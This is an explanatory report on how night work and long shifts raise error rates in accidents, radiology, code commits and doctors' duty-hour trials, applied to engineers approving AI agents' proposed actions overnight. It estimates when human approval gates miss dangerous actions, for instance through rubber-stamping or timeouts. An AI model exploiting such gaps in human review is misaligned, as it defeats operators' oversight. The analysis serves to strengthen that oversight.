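Different abilities also peak at different times of day. In the experiments Folkard reviews, people were fastest at searching text for a target at about 8 p.m., but their short-term memory was best at about 11 a.m. In *Diurnal variation in logical reasoning* (1975), people took two reasoning tests at six times of day. They worked fastest at 2 p.m., but their accuracy fell steadily from the morning onwards. An approver's memory for what the user allowed could therefore be past its peak well before midnight, even if the approver can still scan a log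 quickly.

The hourly record closest to an approval prompt comes from train drivers. Researchers fitted recorders to the cabs of ten locomotives, where a warning light came on about every 20 minutes. If the driver didn't respond within 2.5 seconds, a warning sound played for another 2.5 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, a hooter sounded, and the driver had 30 seconds to stop the train from braking automatically. The hooter sounded 2,238 times. Drivers missed more warnings at night than by day, except just after lunch, even though the light was easier to see in the dark.

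The recorders were automatic, so differences in reporting can't explain this pattern. But the system only tested whether drivers were alert enough to respond. A driver who responded out of habit passed the test, much as a log would show that an approver had reviewed a request when they had clicked Approve without reading it.

### How much riskier is a night shift?

Researchers have studied accidents much more than logging errors. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), a review by Folkard and Tucker, concludes that safety and output may suffer at night. It also finds that safety declines over successive night shifts, with more hours on duty and more time since the last break. Folkard, Lombardi and Tucker (2005), in *Shiftwork*, describe a smaller increase in risk on afternoon shifts than on night shifts.

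Researchers have since pooled 29 studies to estimate how large these effects are. A relative risk of 1.36 means that injuries were 36% more common than in the comparison group:

| Comparison | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift vs morning shift | 1.36 | 1.15–1.60 | 14 |
| Afternoon or evening shift vs morning shift | 1.12 | 0.76–1.64 | 9 |
| Fourth night in a row vs first | 1.36 | 1.14–1.62 | 8 |
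| Fourth morning in a row vs first | 1.09 | 0.90–1.32 | 6 |
| Shift of over 12 hours vs shorter shifts | 1.34 | 1.04–1.51 | 3 |
| 90–119 minutes since a break vs first 30 minutes | 1.62 | 1.00–2.62 | 3 |

The comparison between the fourth night and the first is probably the best evidence that fatigue is part of the cause. A factory has roughly the same staff, supervisors and machines on both nights, so those factors can't easily explain a 36% rise. The main thing that builds up is lost sleep. The much smaller rise over successive morning shifts fits this explanation. (Multiplying the two figures of 1.36 to get the risk on a fourth night would probably overstate it, because the first figure already averages over early and late nights.)

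Swedish research supports the idea that night workers accumulate lost sleep. Fröberg, in *Shift Work and Irregular Working Hours in Sweden*, reports that shift workers slept clearly too little during night-shift weeks, and that the amount they slept differed by up to three hours between shifts. When day workers moved to nights, their daily rhythms had changed only marginally after a week. An engineer on a fourth night shift may therefore be short of sleep and still have a body clock set to daytime.

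The estimates for long shifts are less certain. An older review estimated that accident risk doubles between eight and around 12 hours of work, a much larger increase than the 34% in the table. Reviews of long hours have also relied largely on the same few original studies, some of which had no peer review or statistical analysis.

Injury records can also mislead in either direction. Night shifts often have fewer workers and less supervision, which could raise the injury rate even if nobody is tired. *Night work in industry*, an early survey of factories, attributes higher accident rates at night more to who worked then than to the work or its conditions. Night workers at the time generally had less skill and training, and many spoke little English. But factories often save long production runs for the night, and these are safer because workers don't have to keep resetting the machines.

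Records can understate the real difference between night and day if injuries are under-reported at night. Workers may report fewer of their injuries then if the first-aid room is closed and the supervisor is at home. If they reported 80% of injuries by day but only 60% at night, a recorded relative risk of 1.36 would correspond to a true one of about 1.8.

Comparisons between shift workers and day workers can also mislead, because people who cope badly with nights tend to leave. Fröberg describes a study in which workers on rotating three-shift schedules had no more accidents than day workers, although they felt more at risk. This could mean that night work was safe, or that the workers who remained were unusually good at it. Studies that compare the same workers on different shifts avoid this problem.

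Injuries are also very different from bad approvals. People can get hurt because they are clumsy or slow, which hardly matters when reading a prompt, and a terrible decision at a desk usually doesn't injure the person who makes it. The pooled figures are good evidence that night work causes more mistakes of some kinds, but they give no strong reason to expect a 36% increase in missed dangerous actions.

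### The worst hour is not always 3 a.m.

When researchers have looked at individual hours of the night shift, accident risk has tended to be highest around midnight and then to fall, with only a small rise between 3 and 4 a.m. This pattern suggests that the body clock alone doesn't determine the risk. If it did, accidents would peak during the circadian low.

One explanation is that the work becomes less dangerous as the night goes on. If a crew does its heaviest jobs before 1 a.m. and mostly watches machines at 4 a.m., accidents per hour could fall even while each task becomes riskier. A catch rate avoids this problem because it is measured per dangerous proposal, not per hour. A peak in errors at 3 to 5 a.m. could therefore be clearer in approval data than in accident data, provided the proposals were equally hard to judge at each hour.

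Another record in Folkard's review shows how a routine can create a peak in accidents. Patients at a large hospital had 1,576 minor accidents over five years, with peaks at about 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The peaks probably occurred because patients got up to use the toilet before going to sleep and after waking. A company whose agents run scheduled maintenance at 1 a.m. could see a similar peak in bad approvals at that hour simply because most requests arrive then.

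The accidents also became more frequent over the night, even though most patients were asleep. Folkard points out that it isn't clear whether the patients had become more accident-prone or the nurses less watchful.

Records of sleepiness fit the body clock better, partly because of how people collect them. *Fifty-five years in sleep research* describes 6,052 vehicle crashes that investigators judged fatigue-related, with peaks in the early morning and mid-afternoon. Investigators are presumably more likely to suspect fatigue in a crash at 4 a.m. than in one at 10 a.m., which would exaggerate the early peak. Professional drivers in another study reported nodding off almost as often at about 3 p.m. as at night.

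Fröberg's shift workers thought their own risk was highest between 3 and 6 a.m. *A multidisciplinary approach of workload assessment in real-job situations* reports that shift workers feel least alert at about the same time, between 2 and 6 a.m. In the studies it reviews, lower alertness on the night shift affected memory and discrimination tasks only in their most difficult versions. This conflicts with the finding that lost sleep does more harm to simple tasks. If the pattern in the reviewed studies holds for approvals, the gasworks logs could understate the effect of night work on them, since reading a meter is easier than working out the effects of opening a database.

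### Asleep in the control room

Control room operators have a job fairly similar to supervising AI agents overnight. They watch a mostly automatic system, respond to alarms and occasionally make a decision with serious consequences. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Case Study* (1991) of nuclear control rooms notes that this monitoring requires sustained vigilance but no physical activity. Studies of such tasks have repeatedly found that errors increase after about half an hour of continuous watching, whatever the time of day.

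In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had been sleeping on duty. It found that for at least five months, one or more of the control room staff had at times slept or been inattentive, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift, and that shift managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. The NRC shut the plant down for two years, the first time it had closed a plant because of its operators.

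Peach Bottom is strong evidence that trained people sleep on night duty when the work is dull and nobody checks. Weak management probably let the habit spread, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. It also shows how little accident records can reveal, because the operators' inattention lasted five months without causing an accident, and a count of accidents by hour would have missed all of it.

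An approval gate offers some protection when the person on duty falls asleep, because the agent waits for a response, whereas a reactor keeps running unwatched. This protection fails if the software lets an action go ahead when nobody responds in time, or if the approver wakes just enough to press the button.

Night work can also change who makes a decision. The most senior people are usually asleep, and junior staff may be reluctant to wake them. Junior staff may then make decisions they would refer to a superior during the day, or persuade themselves that a problem can wait until morning. In the database example, even a rested engineer on a well-lit night shift could approve public access because calling the head of security at 3 a.m. feels excessive. A clear rule about whom to wake might help.

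Nuclear regulators have limited operators' hours, but Peach Bottom and similar cases don't provide error rates by hour of the day. Calculating those rates would require counting operators' decisions as well as their mistakes. The same applies to air traffic control, where controllers handle far fewer aircraft at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. Their total errors could fall at night even if each controller became much more likely to make one. Dividing errors by the number of aircraft would help, but it wouldn't account for a single controller covering several positions or having no colleague to spot a conflict.

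### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Writers on fatigue often cite both accidents. According to *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness*, a study of petrochemical operators, investigators mainly blamed these and several other night-time disasters on shift work and on errors by control room staff.

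There were other important causes, though. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* attributes Three Mile Island to human factors and problems with the control system's interface. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. A well-rested crew would have seen the same misleading light, though they might have been quicker to doubt it. For someone approving an agent's action, the equivalent is a message that a command succeeded when the system has not changed.

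At Chernobyl, the night shift was running a safety test planned for the day before. The electricity grid's controller had asked for a delay, so a less prepared crew had to run the test. The reactor also had serious design flaws. Fatigue may have made matters worse, but the delay alone changed who ran the test and what work the night shift had to do.

*Long night shifts are dangerous* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2012) quotes a researcher named Hansen, who lists Chernobyl, several accidents at US nuclear plants and a ship's collision with an oil platform in 2009. All happened between midnight and 6 a.m., which Hansen calls a strong indication that the body clock "played a central role."

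Those six hours make up a quarter of the day, so if accidents were equally likely at any hour, the chance that all four would fall in that period is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But this calculation assumes that someone picked the four accidents without knowing when they happened. People who write about night work look for night-time accidents and have little reason to mention the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which happened in the early afternoon, or the fatal 1999 nuclear accident at Tokaimura, Japan, which happened in the morning.

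Even a complete list of accidents would need a rule for deciding when each one happened. In 1988, a committee of sleep researchers argued that a disproportionate number of destructive errors fall in the two periods of the day when the brain tends towards sleep. Its examples included last-minute decisions before sunrise about launching the space shuttle Challenger (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The shuttle broke apart in the late morning, so the accident counts as a night-time one only if it is classified by when those decisions were made.

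Famous accidents can't show how often tired crews make serious mistakes, because nobody has counted the nights when equally tired crews made none, or the near misses that a colleague caught. The accidents are more useful for showing how a night-time error can combine with a misleading display, a changed schedule or an absent manager.

### Reading scans overnight

Reading medical scans is more like reviewing an agent's proposals than factory work is. Most scans show nothing dangerous, and the radiologist has to notice the exceptions from evidence on a screen. Hospitals can also measure mistakes by having someone read the same scan again. A serious disagreement between the two readings is called a major discrepancy.

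Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, report these major discrepancy rates from an analysis of radiologists' work:

| Type of scan | Day | Evening | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ultrasound and CT | 0.13% | Not given | 0.14% |
| CT angiography (scans of blood vessels) and MRI | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.23% |

Working overnight added about one major discrepancy per 10,000 scans for the first group and eight for the second, whose rate rose by about half. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but the first is too small to matter much in practice.

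These percentages are missed findings as a share of all scans, not as a share of all dangerous findings. Patients scanned at night are more often emergencies, so more of their scans may contain something serious to miss. Suppose that radiologists miss 2% of serious abnormalities at any hour, and that 7.5% of daytime scans and 11.5% of overnight scans contain one. The discrepancy rates would then be 0.15% and 0.23%, as in the table, even if fatigue had no effect. The error rate in an approval log could rise at night for the same reason, if a larger share of the actions that agents proposed then were dangerous.

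An experiment by Hanna and colleagues, described by Aquino and colleagues, avoids this problem by controlling the cases. Radiologists read 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with fractures, after a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour overnight shift. After the night shift, they were more fatigued and their diagnoses were less accurate. They averaged 35.9 seconds per case instead of 24.8, and took 14.9 seconds instead of 11.1 to first look directly at a fracture.

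The extra time radiologists took after night shifts therefore didn't fully protect their accuracy. When they wrongly dismissed a fracture, they had looked at the area for an average of 547 milliseconds after a night shift, compared with 689 after a day shift. They seem to have dismissed some of the important evidence faster, even though they were slower overall. If approvers behave the same way, the total time they spend on a request could be a misleading measure of how carefully they checked it.

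This result is some of the best evidence that night work itself can impair expert review, because staffing and the mix of patients can't explain it and the two shifts were equally long. However, three-quarters of the X-rays showed a fracture, far more than in ordinary work. The test also came at the end of the shift, so an engineer two hours into a night shift might do better.

Time on duty seems to matter in routine work too. Aquino and colleagues cite research in which radiologists' errors occurred nine hours into a shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. A radiologist who starts at 9 p.m. would reach that peak between 7 and 9 a.m., well after the circadian low.

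Not every hospital record shows worse readings overnight. Sammer and colleagues counted the cases that paediatric radiologists had flagged as opportunities to learn from a mistake. The rate of such cases was highest between 5 and 10 p.m. and lowest between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although the overnight radiologists read the most scans per hour.

Differences between the radiologists may explain part of this. Some hospitals have dedicated night teams, whose members know emergency scans well and often choose the work. In one survey, two-thirds of the radiologists who had left an after-hours job did so within three years, so the ones who stay may be those who cope best. Other hospitals leave nights to less experienced doctors. In two surveys, 38% to 43% of institutions had trainees working without a senior radiologist for at least part of the after-hours period. A senior colleague typically rereads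 those scans later, so hospitals may also find more of the night-time errors.

In *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, a study of 2,947 ankle X-rays from an emergency department, the worst time for mistakes again varied. Compared with routine working hours, major discrepancies increased by 7.2% between midnight and 8 a.m., though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Minor discrepancies increased by 16.1% between 8 p.m. and midnight. The study had no exact record of how long each doctor had been working, so it can't separate the effect of the hour from that of time on duty.

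The study suggests that a lighter workload at night could itself lead to more mistakes. That fits the finding by Sammer and colleagues that the busiest radiologists made the fewest errors, and the general difficulty of staying alert when little happens. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from too many requests, so a night-shift engineer could plausibly have too few requests to stay alert one night and too many to review carefully the next.

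### Code committed after midnight

Software projects record who changed what and when, so researchers can compare errors by hour in work much like the engineer's own. In 2011, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam did this for the database PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Changes that developers committed (saved to the project's history) between midnight and 4 a.m. were more likely to introduce a bug than changes at other times, while those committed between 7 a.m. and noon were less likely to.

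Researchers usually identify such changes by finding a later change that fixed a bug, then looking up who last edited the corrected lines, and when. This method misses any bug that nobody has fixed, and it can identify the wrong change if the fault was elsewhere. Those errors would distort the comparison between hours only if they were more common for some hours than others. That could happen if, for example, developers check a colleague's 2 a.m. changes more closely the next day.

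Developers who work late may also differ from those who work during the day. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam found that people who committed code daily introduced fewer bugs, so some of the night-time effect could come from occasional contributors who work on the project after their day jobs. Late changes may also be more urgent or complicated. The recorded time is when the developer committed the code, which may be hours after they made the mistake. A developer might write a faulty function at 4 p.m., spend the evening testing the rest of the program and commit everything at 1 a.m.

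Comparing each developer's night-time changes with their own daytime changes of similar size and type would remove some of these problems. But the result would still apply to people writing code they know well, not to people approving someone else's proposal.

AI agents are making commit records harder to use for studying human mistakes by hour. When a person wrote every change, a commit at 3 a.m. local time usually meant that someone was awake. An agent can now commit code at 3 a.m. while the developer who set the task is asleep, and the developer might review it at 9 a.m. or not at all. Researchers would need to know when a person approved each change, which the commit time alone doesn't show.

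## What happened when hospitals limited the hours of trainee doctors?

Trainee doctors who worked shorter shifts slept more and had fewer lapses of attention, but their patients weren't reliably safer. In a 2004 trial, trainees on long shifts made 36% more serious errors than trainees on short ones. In a larger trial published in 2020, the doctors on short shifts made more errors, apparently because each had more patients. National limits on working hours had no clear effect on patient deaths.

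These hospital studies are more informative about cause than night-time error records, because someone deliberately changed the schedule and researchers could compare the results.

### The limits of 2003 and 2011

After medical school, US doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients under supervision while they train. First-year residents are called interns. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which approves training programmes, introduced the first national limits on residents' hours in 2003. It tightened them in 2011 and partly relaxed them in 2017. Rajaram, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association of the 2011 ACGME Resident Duty Hour Reform With General Surgery*, set out the first two versions in detail. The main change was to the longest permitted shift:

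| | From 2003 | From 2011 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 24 hours, plus 6 for handing over patients | 16 hours | 24 hours, plus 4 |
| Other residents | 24 hours, plus 6 | 24 hours, plus 4 | 24 hours, plus 4 |

Throughout, residents could work at most 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. The 2011 rules also called for closer supervision by senior doctors.

These limits mainly affect how long trainees stay awake and how much sleep they lose, so the evidence is most relevant to a developer who is still answering an agent's prompts after a full day's work. All of the limits still allow work at 3 a.m. For example, an intern whose 16-hour shift starts at 9 p.m. works through the circadian low.

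### Fewer errors in two intensive care units

In 1971, researchers reported that interns made almost twice as many errors reading heart traces after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep. Reading a heart trace is quite similar to approving an agent's action, since the intern has to spot an abnormality in evidence that someone else has collected. But there was little research on whether long shifts led to more errors with real patients.

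Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues compared two schedules for interns in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (2004). On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, and every second shift lasted about 30 hours. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and the longest scheduled shift was about 16 hours. Each intern worked three weeks on one schedule in one unit and three weeks on the other schedule in the other unit. The researchers chose at random which schedule went with which unit.

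Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted possible errors. Two other doctors then judged each incident without knowing which schedule the intern had been working. The table gives serious errors by interns per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the unit for one day):

| | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Reached the patient but did no detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
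| Harmed the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| All serious errors | 136.0 | 100.1 |

The difference in total errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in harm could be. The trial was too small to tell, with only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in harm caused by interns' errors. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

The schedules differed most in diagnostic errors. Interns made 24 serious ones on the long schedule and 3 on the short one, and the rate per patient-day was 5.6 times as high on the long schedule. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a 2023 review, wrongly gives 5.6 as the increase in all medical errors. The exact ratio is very uncertain because one group made only three errors, but the result is relevant here because diagnosis is the part of an intern's job most like judging an agent's explanation of a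 fault. One intern didn't examine a patient's back and missed the rash that pointed to Lyme disease. An engineer who doesn't open the relevant log makes the same kind of mistake.

Other staff caught over half of the interns' serious errors before they reached the patient. In one case, an intern calculated that a patient had retained 20 ml of fluid over the past day and reported that the patient was stable. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for another check, and a senior resident found the true figure was 2,000 ml. An engineer who approves a change alone at 3 a.m. has nobody to ask for a second check. If the engineer makes as many mistakes as a tired intern, more of them could reach the live system.

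The drawback of the new schedule was that interns had to hand over their patients more often. The researchers scheduled an hour's overlap in the evening and provided a template for the handover notes, but the interns never fully adopted the template. The night intern often didn't know the history of patients whom the day intern had admitted. Errors still fell, which suggests that in these units the benefits of the schedule outweighed the harm from poor handovers.

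However, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sleep, since it changed the length of shifts, the total hours and the number of interns at the same time. The observers also knew which schedule each intern was on, so they might have looked harder for errors during the long shifts.

### How much more did the interns sleep?

In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004) monitored 20 interns in the same trial. The interns logged their work and sleep, and several days a week they wore electrodes that recorded when they slept. The electrodes also picked up slow, rolling eye movements while the interns were awake, which the researchers counted as failures of attention.

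| | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 84.9 | 65.4 |
| Hours slept per week | 45.9 | 51.7 |
| Working hours that followed 4 hours' sleep or less in the past 24 | 31% | 13% |

Between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., interns on the long schedule had more than twice as many failures of attention as those on the short one. During the day they had about 1.5 times as many, although that difference could be due to chance.

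The interns gained 19.5 free hours a week but slept for only 5.8 of them. A company that shortens its engineers' on-call duty should also expect them to sleep for only part of the time they gain. Even on the shorter schedule, interns did about an eighth of their work after very little sleep, and they often stayed past their scheduled hours.

The timing of sleep may matter too. The researchers advised interns on the short schedule to nap in the afternoon before a night shift, and they did so about 70% of the time. During the night they slept less than interns on the long schedule (1.3 hours compared with 1.8) but paid better attention. Sleeping before a night shift therefore seems more useful than relying on sleep during it, though the interns on the short schedule had also been working for fewer hours.

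### Using hospitals without residents as a comparison

A single hospital has too few deaths to show whether shorter hours save lives. The national limits let researchers study millions of patients, but comparing death rates before and after a reform would be misleading because treatment was improving anyway.

The limits affected some hospitals much more than others, and this created a natural experiment, a situation in which events outside the researchers' control produce something like a treatment group and a comparison group. A hospital where residents do much of the work had to change its schedules. A hospital with no residents did not, but it had access to the same new drugs and equipment. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of the limits as:

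Effect = change at teaching hospitals − change at other hospitals

Rajaram and colleagues used this method, called difference in differences, to study the 2011 limits. They compared 23 hospitals where residents took part in at least 95% of general surgery operations with 31 where residents took part in 1% or fewer. Over four years, the share of patients who died or had a serious complication within 30 days fell from 11.6% to 9.4% at the teaching hospitals and from 8.7% to 7.1% at the others.

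The rate fell by almost the same proportion at the teaching hospitals (19%) as at the others (18%). In percentage points, the teaching hospitals had the larger fall, 2.2 against 1.6, mainly because they started with a higher rate, so the 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that the limits helped. After adjusting for the patients and their operations, Rajaram and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.20. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and a higher one that patients did worse under the new limits.

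The method assumes that the two groups of hospitals would have followed similar trends without the reform. It also can't separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time. If closer supervision in 2011 prevented some deaths and extra handovers caused others, only the net effect would appear in the data.

### What happened to death rates?

Volpp, Rosen, Rosenbaum and colleagues published two studies of the 2003 limits in 2007. According to HealthDay, a medical news service, one covered over 8.5 million patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and the other 318,636 patients in hospitals for military veterans. Both compared hospitals by their number of residents per bed.

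Among Medicare patients with medical conditions, the death rate rose by 0.42 percentage points at the hospitals with the most residents, relative to hospitals with none. Among surgical patients, it rose by 0.05 points. Either change could be due to chance. PSNet's *Mortality among patients in VA hospitals in the first 2 years* reports that veterans' deaths from four common medical conditions had fallen significantly by the second year, and fell more at hospitals with more residents. Deaths after surgery did not fall significantly.

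It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. The veterans' study found the benefit we'd expect if the limits worked, but the much larger Medicare study found no sign of it.

*Association of the 2011 ACGME Resident Duty Hour Reforms With Mortality* (Patel, Volpp and colleagues, 2014) applied the same method to the stricter limits of 2011, using 6.4 million Medicare admissions to 3,104 hospitals. Deaths and readmissions hardly changed. The odds ratio for death within 30 days was 1.00 for medical patients (95% interval 0.96 to 1.03) and 0.99 for surgical patients (0.94 to 1.04).

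Those intervals are narrow enough to rule out a dramatic change in the first year, but a modest benefit or harm that would still matter is possible. About 6.5% of the patients died within 30 days in the year after the reform. At that rate, the interval for medical patients runs from about two fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions to about two more in a hospital with one resident per bed, compared with a hospital with none.

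### Trials that allowed longer shifts

Two later trials instead let some training programmes exceed the 16-hour limit. The FIRST trial (2016) studied surgical programmes and found no difference in deaths or serious complications. The ACGME then said the stricter rule was unnecessary and let interns work 24 to 28 hours again from 2017.

FIRST was a fairly indirect test of whether long shifts make interns less safe. Most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room, so their tiredness may have little effect on how operations turn out. The trial also let each hospital arrange its own shifts and didn't record how many patients each resident had.

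The iCOMPARE trial (2019) randomly assigned 63 internal medicine programmes to keep the 2011 limits or to have more flexible ones. These are the shares of patients who died within 30 days:

| | Year before | Trial year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible limits | 12.6% | 12.5% | −0.1 points |
| 2011 limits | 12.7% | 12.2% | −0.5 points |

The death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points less under the flexible limits. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept flexible limits if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point or more. The upper end of their estimate was 0.93 points, so the flexible limits narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from no extra deaths to as many as nine per 1,000 patients, though people often quote the trial as if it had shown that longer shifts were harmless.

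The rules also made little difference to how much interns slept. HealthDay (2019) gives averages of 6.85 hours a day under the flexible limits and 7.03 under the stricter ones, a gap of about 11 minutes. soon.works' *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?* says these figures come from 398 interns who wore activity monitors for 14 days, and that the researchers couldn't show that alertness was no worse under the flexible limits. The trial tested scheduling rules, and because both groups slept almost equally long, it provides little evidence about the effects of sleep.

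### More sleep, more errors

The ROSTERS trial (2020) did change how much doctors slept. Several of the researchers had worked on the Boston trial, and they expected the same benefit in six children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of up to 16 hours, in random order. The residents were in their second year or later. As in Boston, observers followed them around the clock, and reviewers who didn't know the schedule judged the errors.

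Residents slept 52.9 hours a week on the short schedule and 49.1 on the long one. They slept less than four hours in 9% of 24-hour periods on the short schedule, compared with 25% on the long one. They also had fewer lapses of attention. Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues report in *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* that residents averaged 2.9 lapses in a ten-minute reaction test on the short schedule and 6.8 on the long one. By the fourth week of long shifts, residents performed worse at the start of a shift than they had at the end of one in the first week.

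Yet residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the short schedule and 79.0 on the long one. The rate was 23% higher on the short schedule, or 53% higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between the units and for the order of the schedules. The rate of preventable harm from residents' errors was also about four times as high on the short schedule, mostly because of very large increases in two units.

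On the short schedule, errors fell by about three-quarters in one of the six units, didn't clearly change in two and rose in three. In one of those three, residents made almost six times as many errors.

Workload is the most likely explanation. Residents had an average of 8.8 patients each on the short schedule, 31% more than the 6.7 they had on the long one. Errors rose in the three units that already had the most patients per resident and fell in the unit that had the fewest. The Boston hospital had added a fourth intern to keep the workload steady, but most of the ROSTERS units had to give each resident more patients.

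The statistics don't prove this, though. When the researchers adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, the short schedule appeared to cut errors by 46%. When they grouped workloads into bands instead, the estimate was a 26% reduction with four bands and a 32% increase with three. Because the estimate changes direction with the choice of bands, we can't use it to work out how the short schedule would have performed with enough staff. The analysis by Rahman and colleagues, which found 52% fewer errors after adjusting for workload, has the same weakness.

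Their paper also gives a more modest estimate of how attention relates to errors, in which each extra lapse in the reaction test went with about 1% more serious errors. At that rate, cutting lapses from 6.8 to 2.9 would prevent about 4% of errors, far too little to offset a large increase in workload. The true effect of tiredness is probably bigger, because residents took the test on only about one shift a week and a reaction test misses other effects of lost sleep. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that halving its engineers' lapses would halve the number of dangerous actions they approve.

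### Can tired doctors make more errors without more patients dying?

The Boston result and the studies of death rates are compatible, because most errors don't kill anyone. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, a 2014 commentary, warns against equating potential or harmless errors with harm or death.

Suppose that 10% of patients die within 30 days, and that 3% of those deaths would not have happened without a resident's error. Suppose also that shorter shifts prevent 26% of residents' errors, as they did in Boston, and the same share of the fatal ones. The death rate would then fall from 10% to 9.92%. That would save about 800 lives per million admissions, but the odds ratio would be 0.99, much too close to 1 for Patel and colleagues to have distinguished it from no effect.

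A company comparing outages before and after it changed its on-call schedule would have the same problem. Most wrongly approved actions might do no visible damage, and most outages have other causes. Planted test requests, like Anthropic's fake prompt, would be a more sensitive measure.

Other staff can also catch a doctor's error before it kills the patient. The nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors who caught so many errors in Boston were present under both schedules. Good supervision can make a tired resident's mistakes less dangerous and so make the benefit of rest harder to detect.

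Limits on hours sometimes barely change what trainees do. Almost every training programme had to reorganise to meet the 2011 limits, since 94% had said a year earlier that their interns exceeded 16 hours, according to Patel and colleagues. But the 2023 review describes a study of paediatric residents in which an earlier set of limits made no significant difference to how long they worked or slept. If residents stay late to finish their work, or use the free time for something other than sleep, a study of the rule will underestimate how much real rest could help.

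Handovers can also cancel out some of the benefit. Landrigan and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In one hospital, errors fell after a new schedule cut residents' hours and also meant that senior residents covered fewer patients they didn't know. New York State's limits cut hours too, but residents covered more unfamiliar patients, and medical complications rose. Both studies compared results before and after the change without a randomised control group, so something else could explain the difference. The ROSTERS results are less clear about handovers, since evening handovers increased in all six units but errors rose in only three.

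The Boston researchers originally planned a "night float" system, in which separate doctors work nights so that the others can sleep. They abandoned it because they worried that these doctors would know the patients less well and might be short of sleep themselves.

### A rested approver still needs the history

Replacing a tired approver with a rested one is like shortening a doctor's shift. Both bring in someone more alert, but that person may know less about the case and may already be busy.

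In the database example, suppose the engineer has been awake for 20 hours but has worked on the fault since the evening and knows that the security team closed public access that afternoon. A colleague in another time zone has just started work after a good night's sleep. If the engineer passes on the request without mentioning the closure, the colleague will see only a broken connection and a quick way to restore it, and could be more likely than the tired engineer to approve the dangerous fix.

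A useful handover would include what the user originally allowed, what the agent has already changed, and which proposals the engineer has refused and why. Interns in the Boston trial had a handover template and often didn't use it, so relying on a form is risky. A short conversation might work better. Engineers also have an advantage over doctors, because an agent's log can preserve every step, though this only helps if the colleague taking over has time to read it.

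Reviewers' time is harder to provide. If three engineers each review 20 requests a day and another 18 arrive overnight, holding those 18 until morning delays them and gives each engineer 26 to review. That is a 30% increase, about the same as the increase in patients per resident in ROSTERS. A team with time to spare might handle this safely, but a team that already skims its requests could miss more dangerous actions by day than tired colleagues would have missed at night.

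The Boston hospital avoided this problem by adding a fourth intern to a team of three. A company that wants rested people to make its riskiest decisions may also need to add staff, or have its agents ask for fewer approvals.

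## How much worse is a night-time approval likely to be?

A careful approver who misses about 60% of dangerous actions by day would probably miss about 66% on a night shift, 72% after 20 hours awake and 78% in the first few minutes after waking. These figures are inferences from related tasks, and their ranges are wide. The range for someone who has stayed up late includes doing better at night than by day.

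### A multiplier with a ceiling

The simplest model multiplies the daytime miss rate by a number, k, that represents the effect of the night:

Night-time miss rate = min(1, k × daytime miss rate)

A k of 1 means the night makes no difference, and a k below 1 means the approver does better at night. The "min" caps the result at 1, because nobody can miss more than all of the dangerous actions. The table shows how many more of every 1,000 dangerous actions would get through at night:

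| Daytime catch rate | Missed by day | Extra if k = 1.1 | Extra if k = 1.5 | Extra if k = 2 | Extra if the approver catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 864 | 86 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 40% | 600 | 60 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 900 |

The first row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Even if people like them approved everything at night, at most 136 more dangerous actions per 1,000 would get through, an increase of 16%. An approver who catches 90% by day would let through 100 more if their miss rate doubled, and 900 more if they approved everything. The hour therefore matters most where daytime review is good. A company whose engineers click through prompts all day has a bigger problem than night-time approvals.

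### Why not use the accident figures?

Injuries are about 36% more common on night shifts than on morning shifts, but that doesn't justify setting k to 1.36. For Anthropic's testers, that value would give an impossible night-time miss rate of 118%, and capping the rate at 100% wouldn't make 1.36 the right value.

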